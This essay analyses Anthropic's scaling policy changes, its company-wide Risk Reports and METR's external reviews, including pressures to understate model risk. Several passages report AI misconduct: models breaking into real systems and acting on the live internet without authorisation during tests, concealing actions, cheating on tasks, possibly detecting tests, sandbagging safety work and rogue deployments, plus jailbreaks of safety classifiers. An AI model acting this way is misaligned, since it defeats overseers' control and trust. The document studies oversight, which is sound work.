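JPMorgan's investment unit got under its risk limit for a time because a new model lowered its measured risk. Anthropic's staff had a similar reason to prefer low measurements of their models' abilities. Until February 2026, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required expensive protections at each dangerous level of ability, and a halt in training if the company couldn't provide them.

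Most of what outsiders know about the policy's internal effects comes from Holden Karnofsky. He helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, devise this kind of policy in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He then led the redesign that replaced the old policy, so his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is partly a defence of his own project. But he credits the old policy with some successes and blames himself for some of its faults, which makes his criticisms easier to believe.

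### Thresholds and required safeguards

The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with higher numbers for stricter measures. Each level had a deployment standard, to stop people from misusing a model, and a security standard, to stop them from stealing its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer's safeguards.

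A capability threshold determined when Anthropic had to move up a level. The table shows the thresholds in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | What the model could do | Protection required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
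| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4 deployment and security, still to be defined |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Speed up AI progress dramatically, fitting about two years' worth into one | At least ASL-4 security |

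Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Staff set out the evidence in a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. If the required protections weren't ready, they could approve equally strong temporary measures. Without such measures, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

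A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models' risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

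### Getting departments to work together

A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training, such as disguising a request for a weapon recipe as part of a story. To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, Anthropic used classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) counts the classifiers among the old policy's successes. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's researchers prioritized them largely because of the policy.

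Once Anthropic had invented the classifiers, engineers had to build them into the live product, keep them fast and cheap to run, and adjust the product whenever they changed. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same checks. These people had different managers, other urgent work and their own opinions about what was dangerous.

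If the protection works only when six teams all do their part, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, it works only 26% of the time. If a shared goal raises each team's chance to 95%, the protection works 74% of the time. Karnofsky describes much the same effect without numbers. Once everyone knew that leadership had publicly promised strong resistance to jailbreaks, anyone who endangered that goal met objections and could expect a colleague to take it to a superior.

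The Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated the work, met regularly with people from many departments and took part in decisions across the company that might weaken the protections. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the officer approved models, checked major contracts for compliance, made sure the work had enough resources and interpreted unclear passages. By contrast, the responsible-AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had to rely on goodwill for such cooperation.

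When Anthropic released version 2.0 of the policy in October 2024, it made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. He succeeded another co-founder. Their rank probably helped, since few colleagues could ignore a founder. However, a chief science officer also has an interest in the models whose release he must approve, a conflict that banks try to avoid by separating risk officers from the business. Under the policy, complaints about the officer's own conduct would go to the board.

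The effort's effect on safety is harder to judge. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, estimated in a comment on Karnofsky's essay that anyone could jailbreak any model with roughly ten hours of work. Another commenter replied that Habryka's example concerned a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 protections did not cover at the time. The people behind the example later got past the biological filters as well, in about 40 hours. They reported the weakness, and it has since been fixed. The classifiers therefore seem to make attacks slower and easier to notice, without making them impossible. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the attention it got.

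In May 2025, Anthropic produced a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. The report had a subtle effect on later decisions. When colleagues proposed changing a classifier or exempting a customer, Karnofsky often heard someone point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. They could still make the change if they had a good reason.

### Security and Goodhart's law

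The policy also led Anthropic to hire more security staff, which Karnofsky considers an improvement. He is less sure about their priorities. Much of the effort went into a few measures that seemed especially useful for meeting the ASL-3 security standard, above all limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems.

Limits on the rate of outgoing data work because model weights are very large. In a hypothetical case, a thief could copy a two-terabyte file in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A limit of 10 megabits per second would stretch that to more than 18 days, and someone would probably notice. But the same limit would delay the theft of a 100-megabyte file of customer records by little more than a minute.

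Karnofsky considers the limits on outgoing data a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all kinds of attack. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people use it as a target. Before any standard existed, a company with strict limits probably had good security in general, because only a large and careful security team would have got round to installing them. Once the limits become a way to meet a standard, a company can install them first and put off patching its software. They still slow down a thief, but they are much weaker evidence about the rest of the company's defences.

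Neglecting ordinary security could be the right choice if stolen weights would do much more harm than other breaches. Suppose a team has time either to cut the yearly chance of weight theft from 4% to 0.5% or to cut the chance of an ordinary serious breach from 10% to 5%. Protecting the weights is better only if their theft would be more than about 1.4 times as harmful as an ordinary breach. A standard that covers only weights can discourage a team from making that comparison.

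The evidence of a similar problem in Anthropic's testing is firmer, because the company recorded the problem long before Karnofsky had to justify his redesign. The first version of the policy required comprehensive tests every three months. Anthropic found that this schedule forced teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

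Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it should stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. Others assumed a lower bar, which Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the limits on outgoing data. Version 2.2 of the standard settled on the lower bar by excluding employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights from the threats it covered. According to Anthropic's version history, earlier versions had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The new wording may have been a sensible clarification, but it also made the standard easier to meet, and it took effect in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3 and had to meet it.

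### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4, but staff generally understood it to mean protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

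This undermined the planning. ASL-3 had been an ambitious goal people could work towards, but for ASL-4 they could either gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to a five-kilometre race, which he runs faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record.

Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that the company's protections would be strong enough in time. A finding that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he expected it to bring the public little benefit because competitors would carry on. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. In a reply to a commenter, he added that the pressure was psychological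 and did not come from executives.

Pressure of this kind matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often was. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the tests staff could run quickly. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

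Small judgements can add up. Suppose the chance that a model has crossed a threshold is fairly estimated at 12%, and the company will rule this out only if the estimate is below 5%. The estimate depends on five choices, such as how skilled an attacker to assume and how to score a half-correct answer. If the assessors make each choice in the convenient direction, and each lowers the estimate by a fifth, the result is 12% × 0.8⁵, or 3.9%. A reviewer who checked the choices one at a time might find each one defensible and approve them all.

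Anthropic did activate ASL-3 under similar uncertainty, when the protections were practical to implement. OpenAI likewise declared GPT-6 Astra Critical when doing so meant a delay of weeks rather than years. These cases fit Karnofsky's view that the size of the penalty determines whether a developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold. They can't confirm it, because no one has published a case in which a developer suppressed a finding to avoid a pause.

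It is also uncertain whether the penalty would have been as large as he feared. To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls RAND's highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible". But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, equates the ASL-4 security standard with SL4, the next level down. The quotation is therefore weak evidence that ASL-4 was unachievable, though Anthropic had warned that AI R&D-5 might require a stronger standard.

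### What replaced the promise to pause

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company keeps its ASL-3 protections regardless of what its competitors do. Security against state-backed hackers is now a recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. The new version also drops the implied promise to pause, the AI R&D-4 threshold, and the written case that threshold required.

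Regular Risk Reports now describe how dangerous the models are, but there is no fixed penalty for a bad result. Anthropic also sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, such as building an internal team or system that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It will grade its own progress but does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

Karnofsky expects a team that misses a goal to face embarrassment, annoyed leaders and consequences in its performance reviews. This is a rare public indication that safety goals affect how an AI developer judges its staff, though it comes from an essay, not the policy. Such consequences would make the Roadmap a set of team targets as well as a plan.

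Anthropic chose the Roadmap's goals partly by asking the people who would do the work whether it was feasible. This should keep it from setting another impossible standard, but people who expect to be judged on a goal have a reason to ask for an easy one. Lovallo and colleagues noticed managers similarly setting profit targets they were sure to reach. Anthropic can also change the Roadmap, although it says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it failed to carry out the work.

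### The case for tying a company's hands

Some critics think Karnofsky's reason for abolishing a rigid rule is the best argument for having one. The commenter aysja argued that if Anthropic is tempted to understate risk because of what it would lose by pausing, it may be unfit to govern itself. Removing the pause requirement removes that temptation, but it also leaves Anthropic free to release a dangerous model.

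Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a two-part critique from April 2026. To outsiders, the purpose of the levels was to make Anthropic keep its commitments even if that proved expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. The new policy often recommends a "strong argument" that a risk is under control. In the second part, he points out that Anthropic would judge the strength of its own argument, and that a company can always convince itself if enough is at stake. He also worries that Anthropic will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause.

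Karnofsky replied to aysja that feeling unhealthy pressure is not a failure of governance, since people also feel pressure not to admit mistakes. He argued that a stricter policy is not always safer. A company that binds itself years in advance may spend heavily on a measure that does little good, while staff follow the letter of the rule and come to resent safety work in general.

The disagreement is partly about where motivated reasoning does the most damage. The old policy made it hard to release a model after an unfavourable finding, but the people who decided on the finding knew the consequences. Under the new policy, staff can report a danger more freely, but leaders have more room to explain it away. Karnofsky's approach is better if the company mainly lacks honest information. If leaders already know about the danger and want to launch anyway, the critics are right that only a fixed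 rule would hinder them.

Even the old rule was not very firm, because Anthropic's board could change it. Changing it took about a year of work, according to Karnofsky, so the rule did slow the company down. But the change came before anyone could see whether Anthropic would have paused.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but its staff often spoke as if the commitment were firm. One employee's post, *RSPs are pauses done right*, presented such policies as a concrete alternative to vaguer calls for a pause. In 2023, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Mowshowitz quotes this exchange and Habryka's statement that employees told him more than a dozen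 times that the policy bound the company.

Hubinger says critics have mistaken his description of the policy for a promise that it would never change. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave too strong an impression, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who made important decisions because of it.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, conceded that the company and many of its employees, himself included, had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. Thomas had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so some people probably relied on the commitments, though nobody knows how many.

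Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic should pause merely because it said it would. He thanks the company for admitting the change before a launch forced it to. But he thinks it should face consequences, because public anger was the only way to enforce a voluntary commitment. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that a looser policy is a worse one. The two views are partly compatible, since a company can be right to change a bad policy and still deserve less trust when it makes its next commitment.

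Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but became more positive. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted that it would ever pause. If Anthropic had retained the promise and then used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. But they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain level of capability.

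Their point about the escape clause also applies to the new policy. A case that relies heavily on marginal risk needs extra approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the company's managers have some reason to play down that reliance.

### Divided departments and commercial pressure

If a single person did every job at Anthropic, the difficulty of getting the classifiers into every product would largely disappear, because it came from departments having different managers and priorities. This is the clearest example in Karnofsky's account of a divided organisation making a risk harder to control, and of a company-wide goal helping.

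The pressure not to declare a threshold crossed would have remained, because a pause would have hurt the whole company. Unlike in Thaler's story, the people at the top also had a great deal to lose, so no bonus scheme for assessors would have solved the problem. A scheme that tied assessors' pay to the company's growth could have made it worse.

The narrow focus of the security work falls between the two. Karnofsky attributes it to the wording of the standard, and one person working alone could have made the same mistake. But a security team that has to meet a standard may find it harder to argue for different work than the chief executive would. This is an inference, because Karnofsky doesn't describe how Anthropic judged the team.

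Competition also explains most of the policy change. Kaplan said it made no sense for Anthropic to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. If the leadership understands a model's risks and releases it because of competition, the release is acceptable to the firm as a whole, whatever its effect on the public. Better communication between departments would not prevent such a release. Williams and Freund argue that, by Anthropic's own logic, the remedy is regulation that also binds its competitors, and that the company should campaign harder for it.

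## Risk reports that cover a whole AI company

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but he thought OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and was not taking enough care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

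Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which it looks for problems in its products and improves the safeguards in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He cited the Hugging Face incident as one example. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which rely on layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

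OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. There was some evidence for the last claim. In the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin also reports. This shows that a review of a single launch can stop it.

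Such a review is less suited to showing how risk builds up across launches. Suppose each of 12 launches has an independent 2% chance of causing a serious failure. The company has a 22% chance of at least one serious failure (1 − 0.98¹²). The 12 safety reports could all correctly state the 2% risk without any of them including the combined figure. Robinson's complaint was mainly about culture, so a different kind of report would not have satisfied him. But a company's leaders can't decide whether to accept the combined risk until somebody calculates it.

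### What an Anthropic Risk Report covers

Anthropic publishes system cards too, and since February 2026 its policy has also required Risk Reports. It introduced them when it gave up its promise to pause. A Risk Report describes the company's models as of a chosen coverage date, up to 30 days before publication.

| | System card | Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model or launch | Everything released to the public, plus the riskiest internal models |
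| Timing | With the launch | Every three to six months |
| Harms | Severe harms and many lesser ones | Catastrophic harms only |
| Main question | Is this model safe enough to release? | How much risk do the company's models pose, and do the benefits justify it? |

Internal models matter because a developer can use a model for months without launching it. A model that writes the company's training code, for example, could sabotage its successors even if no customer ever used it. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must cover an internal model if it decides the model poses significantly more risk than those in earlier reports, either from harmful goals or from automating research. It must always cover a model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes between reports that an internal model has become much riskier, it then has 30 days to publish an analysis.

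This rule depends on Anthropic's own judgement of what "significantly exceed" means. A team that wanted to avoid the extra work could call each of ten small increases in risk insignificant, although together they might be large. The regular reports limit this problem because each one must cover every model the company has released by then.

Once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved a report, at least 200 employees receive the full text, and most other staff receive a version with few redactions. This gives people outside the safety teams a chance to notice mistakes, such as a safeguard that the report describes but the product they work on lacks. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give the full text to all staff with regular clearance. The company changed this because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

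Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits of its models to the world justify their risks. This test is broader than whether a risk is acceptable to the firm as a whole, since it counts harm to people with no connection to the company. But the people who apply the test run a company that earns money from the models, and the policy doesn't give a method for weighing a small chance of catastrophe against benefits such as faster medical research.

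### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with 15 July as the coverage date. It ran to 186 pages and covered three threats:

- Misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to important systems acts on goals its developer did not intend.
- Automated research and development, where AI speeds up technical progress so much that it endangers international security.
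- Chemical and biological weapons, where a model helps people make them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment estimate, the most elaborate of the three, on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Other claims deal separately with known faults, hidden faults that appear only in certain situations, and hidden faults that affect everything a model does. Anthropic argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if such faults existed. It is less confident of this for the last kind of fault than for the other two, and calls prevention in that case only "somewhat likely".

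Anthropic bases its claim that a hidden, pervasive fault is very unlikely on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour, its study of how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each is modest evidence, and Anthropic says the experiments and the study of training make such a fault only "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify greater confidence only if they don't share a weakness. If models behave well whenever they suspect a test, both the alignment test results and Anthropic's impression of earlier models could be misleading. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

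The table simplifies the argument to three steps and gives each an invented probability. A catastrophe happens only if all three go wrong.

| | Current model | Better at covert action | Better at covert action, which also weakens the other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can act covertly | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| It has a hidden, pervasive fault | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| The safeguards fail | 40% | 40% | 80% |
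| Chance of catastrophe | 0.08% | 0.8% | 3.2% |

In the second column, the risk rises tenfold because one defence has disappeared. In the third, it rises fortyfold because a model that is good at hiding its actions would also make faults harder to find and safeguards easier to defeat. An estimate that relies mainly on a model's limited abilities can therefore go out of date quickly, even if it was correct on the coverage date.

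### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for most of the previous year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it very low, "but not fully negligible", for the models deployed in summer 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from a new model as very low but higher than before. The model had sometimes been willing to misbehave to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases earlier versions had hidden what they were doing. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which had mistakenly described the risk as "low" instead of "very low". Seven weeks later, the August report, which included Mythos 5 among the main models it assessed, rated the risk as "low".

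A series of incidents during cybersecurity tests led to the change. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases because an outside company had set up its test environment incorrectly. In another test, by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for all these tests. A later Anthropic system card attributes the new rating to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents, though Anthropic thought the evidence might still have supported "very low".

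Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both faults in system cards published at launch, but it raised the company's overall rating only after the models had broken into real systems. The earlier rating may still have been reasonable, since a fault seen in a test may never cause harm in practice. But the case suggests that collecting all the warnings in one report is not enough if nobody has decided in advance how much a warning should change the overall rating.

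ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic also raised its risk estimate for known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months. (The article counts four threats because it treats known and novel weapons separately.) A company-wide report is well placed to reveal this kind of problem. If several models relied on the classifiers during those months, a reviewer who checked each launch separately could have made the same wrong assumption every time.

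In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he had been sceptical of company-wide risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming information that it didn't have to. In praising the company, he assumes that it didn't leave out the most alarming information.

### Three ratings without a sum

Anthropic's policy requires a risk assessment for each threat and an overall one, but it doesn't explain how to combine the individual assessments. The ratings are words, which can't be added. If "low" meant anything below a 1% chance per year, three independent threats at 0.9% each would all be rated "low", but the chance of at least one occurring in a year would be about 2.7%.

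Verbal ratings also make it hard to tell how much a risk has changed. A move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk had doubled or that it was 20 times higher. Anthropic has some reason to avoid numbers, since a figure such as 0.3% would suggest a precision that nobody has. A range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure. It would also be more useful than a word, because leaders could see whether the top of the range was above the most they would accept, although the policy doesn't set such a maximum.

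The three threats are also connected. Anthropic's policy warns that automating AI research could speed up progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly. A rise in the research rating should therefore increase the estimates for weapons and misalignment in the following year, even if current models haven't changed. Banks face a similar problem when losses at different trading desks are correlated, but they can estimate the correlation from thousands of past trading days.

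Even an accurate sum of the three threats would not equal the company's total risk, because Risk Reports leave out less severe harms, which Anthropic deals with in other ways. For example, a chatbot that flattered millions of users might not affect any of the ratings.

### What METR found

Anthropic has asked METR to review parts of its risk reports since the 2025 pilot. METR's reviewers have usually agreed that the risk was as low as Anthropic thought, but they have found its evidence much less convincing.

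In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to reveal much about the risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Small surveys are weak evidence. If 20 randomly chosen employees all say a model can't replace a researcher, up to 14% of the whole staff might still think it can.

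METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating an important field. Anthropic therefore reached a conclusion METR accepted, but on evidence METR considered inadequate, and a company that does this may be wrong the next time.

METR's review of the August misalignment section was more critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate" as a basis for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident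 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is a serious criticism of the August report as a tool for decisions, even if the report's conclusion was correct. If METR is right, Anthropic's leaders could read another reassuring report after the models had become dangerous. METR called its review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so it could not check the company's claims against its systems.

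In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had far better access for this review, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data.

### A threshold that is hard to apply

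Deciding what counts as automated research is part of the difficulty. Under Anthropic's policy, its models reach the main threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also reach it if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if computing power and better methods had together been making training 9 times as effective each year, doubling the speed would mean making it about 81 times as effective, or two years' progress in one.

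On 8 July 2026, a week before the August report's coverage date, Anthropic changed the threshold's wording to settle a disputed case. Suppose a standard measure of AI ability has been rising by 10 points a year, and obstacles would now slow it to 5 points a year without AI assistance. If AI tools keep progress at 10 points, they have doubled what it would otherwise have been. Under the new wording, this does not cross the threshold, because progress is no faster than before.

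Anthropic's reasoning is sensible, since steady progress gives little sign of the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. But the company writes the definition, measures its own models against it and benefits if they are found to be below the threshold. JPMorgan's investment unit had a similar advantage when it adopted a new risk model while over its limit. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the definition to get a better result, and it openly listed the change. It could reduce suspicion by publishing the result under both the old and new wording.

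### How independent is the outside review?

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. Because Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, it usually also decides whether a review is required. So far, it has exceeded this minimum by inviting reviews of models it considered well below the threshold.

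Outside reviewers also normally receive a report after the chief executive has approved it. They get it within a week of when Anthropic's board does, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. METR published its two reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report, too late to affect its approval, though they could still help with the next report. Anthropic says it wants to move the outside review earlier.

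METR's access has improved. For the October misalignment review, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part, although it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. That month, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team, and gave up any veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), a Japanese news report titled *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

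Anthropic can still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That would be bad for both safety and Anthropic's business, so outsiders can't tell which concern mattered more. METR could publish its main conclusions and a list of the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But METR said much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and readers have to trust the interpretation it chose.

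Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to restrain it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's comparison of METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

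Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. The argument about independence is weaker, because METR has repeatedly published criticism that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. But those criticisms concerned the quality of the evidence, and METR agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. Its independence would be tested more severely if it judged a risk unacceptable just before an important launch.

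### METR's assessment of four companies

METR has also assessed companies directly instead of reviewing what they write about themselves. Its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, was a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March. URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, describes it as an assessment of companies rather than particular models.

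The same agent can be harmless at one company and dangerous at another, depending on which systems it can reach, how much of its work people check and how quickly somebody could shut it down. Testing the model alone can't measure these factors, and different teams are usually responsible for them.

All four companies gave METR access for the assessment. In a progress report, METR (2026) says that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's agents. METR looked mainly at "rogue deployments", in which agents would operate without the company's permission or control. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR also analysed 44 documented cases of misaligned behaviour and found cheating in 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks.

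METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust. A company would therefore have had a good chance of shutting one down. As in METR's later reviews of Anthropic, the reassurance came largely from what the agents could not do.

The assessment left out indirect ways of undermining human control. Anthropic's own reports cover some of these, such as an agent that deliberately does slightly worse work across many safety projects. An outsider would find this especially hard to detect, because each flaw could pass for an ordinary mistake. The four companies' agents may also have changed a good deal in the two months between the end of the assessment period, on 16 March, and publication.

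### Have these reports changed any decisions?

There is no clear public example of a company-wide report leading a developer to stop something its teams had approved, or to allow something a team had blocked. Criticism has, however, changed how the reports describe risks. When METR reviewed the February section on automated research, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and it had already reviewed two successive versions of an earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

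The timing of Risk Reports makes reversals unlikely. A report describes models that the company is already using, so it can recommend withdrawing one but cannot prevent its first use. When Anthropic starts using a risky internal model between reports, the next report only has to discuss whether the decision still looks reasonable. Everyone involved has a reason to conclude that it does, because withdrawing a model would upset customers and embarrass the people who approved it.

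The higher misalignment rating did not stop Anthropic from launching its next model, Claude Fable 5.1, with a system card that repeated the new rating of "low". If "low" was within the company's risk appetite, launching was the right decision by its own standards and is no sign that the report failed. Anthropic also changed its security and alignment practices in August, but presented those changes as a response to the incidents. The August report also covers an unreleased model called Model 2, and Mowshowitz could only guess why Anthropic had kept it internal.

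False rejections are even less likely to be noticed. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to look back at decisions to use models internally, but not at projects that reviewers refused or delayed. A report could therefore show that the company's risk was well below the level it would accept without anyone asking whether a blocked project could now go ahead. An appendix listing the largest refusals and the reasons for them would let the chief executive see both kinds of error. It would also give cautious reviewers some protection, because colleagues could see that leadership had read their reasons and agreed.

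### Marginal risk and the industry's total

A company's total risk leaves out the risk from other developers. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for competitors by considering marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to what already exists. Low marginal risk can be a good argument for release, because withholding a model protects nobody if it helps criminals no more than several others that anyone can already download.

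The argument works best for misuse, because an attacker can choose between models. For example, five developers might each have a model that would let an attacker cause $100 billion of damage, with a 10% chance of an attack each year. Strong safeguards cost each company $100 million. If only one company pays for them, the attacker uses another company's model and the risk remains at 10%. If all five pay, the risk falls to 1%, which prevents $9 billion of damage a year on average for a total cost of $500 million. A company that considers only its own contribution would conclude that safeguards are a waste of money.

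This is narrow framing by whole companies instead of divisions. Thaler's division heads each judged one project without considering the others, and here each company judges its own models while treating its competitors' behaviour as fixed. Narrow framing made the division heads too cautious, but it makes these companies too bold. It is also harder to correct here, because no one runs all five AI companies, whereas Thaler's chief executive could order all 23 projects to go ahead.

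Marginal risk is a much weaker excuse for accidents inside a company. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is 4.9%. The fifth company adds almost one percentage point, even though the other four already pose the same danger. A policy that allows comparisons with competitors should therefore separate harm that an attacker could do with another company's model from risks that each developer adds.

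Comparisons can also raise the accepted level of risk over time. Suppose every company allows itself to release a model 10% riskier than the most dangerous one on the market. After eight such releases by different companies, the risk has more than doubled, though no single release added much. OpenAI requires itself to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, which should prevent this if OpenAI can judge the rival's safeguards accurately.

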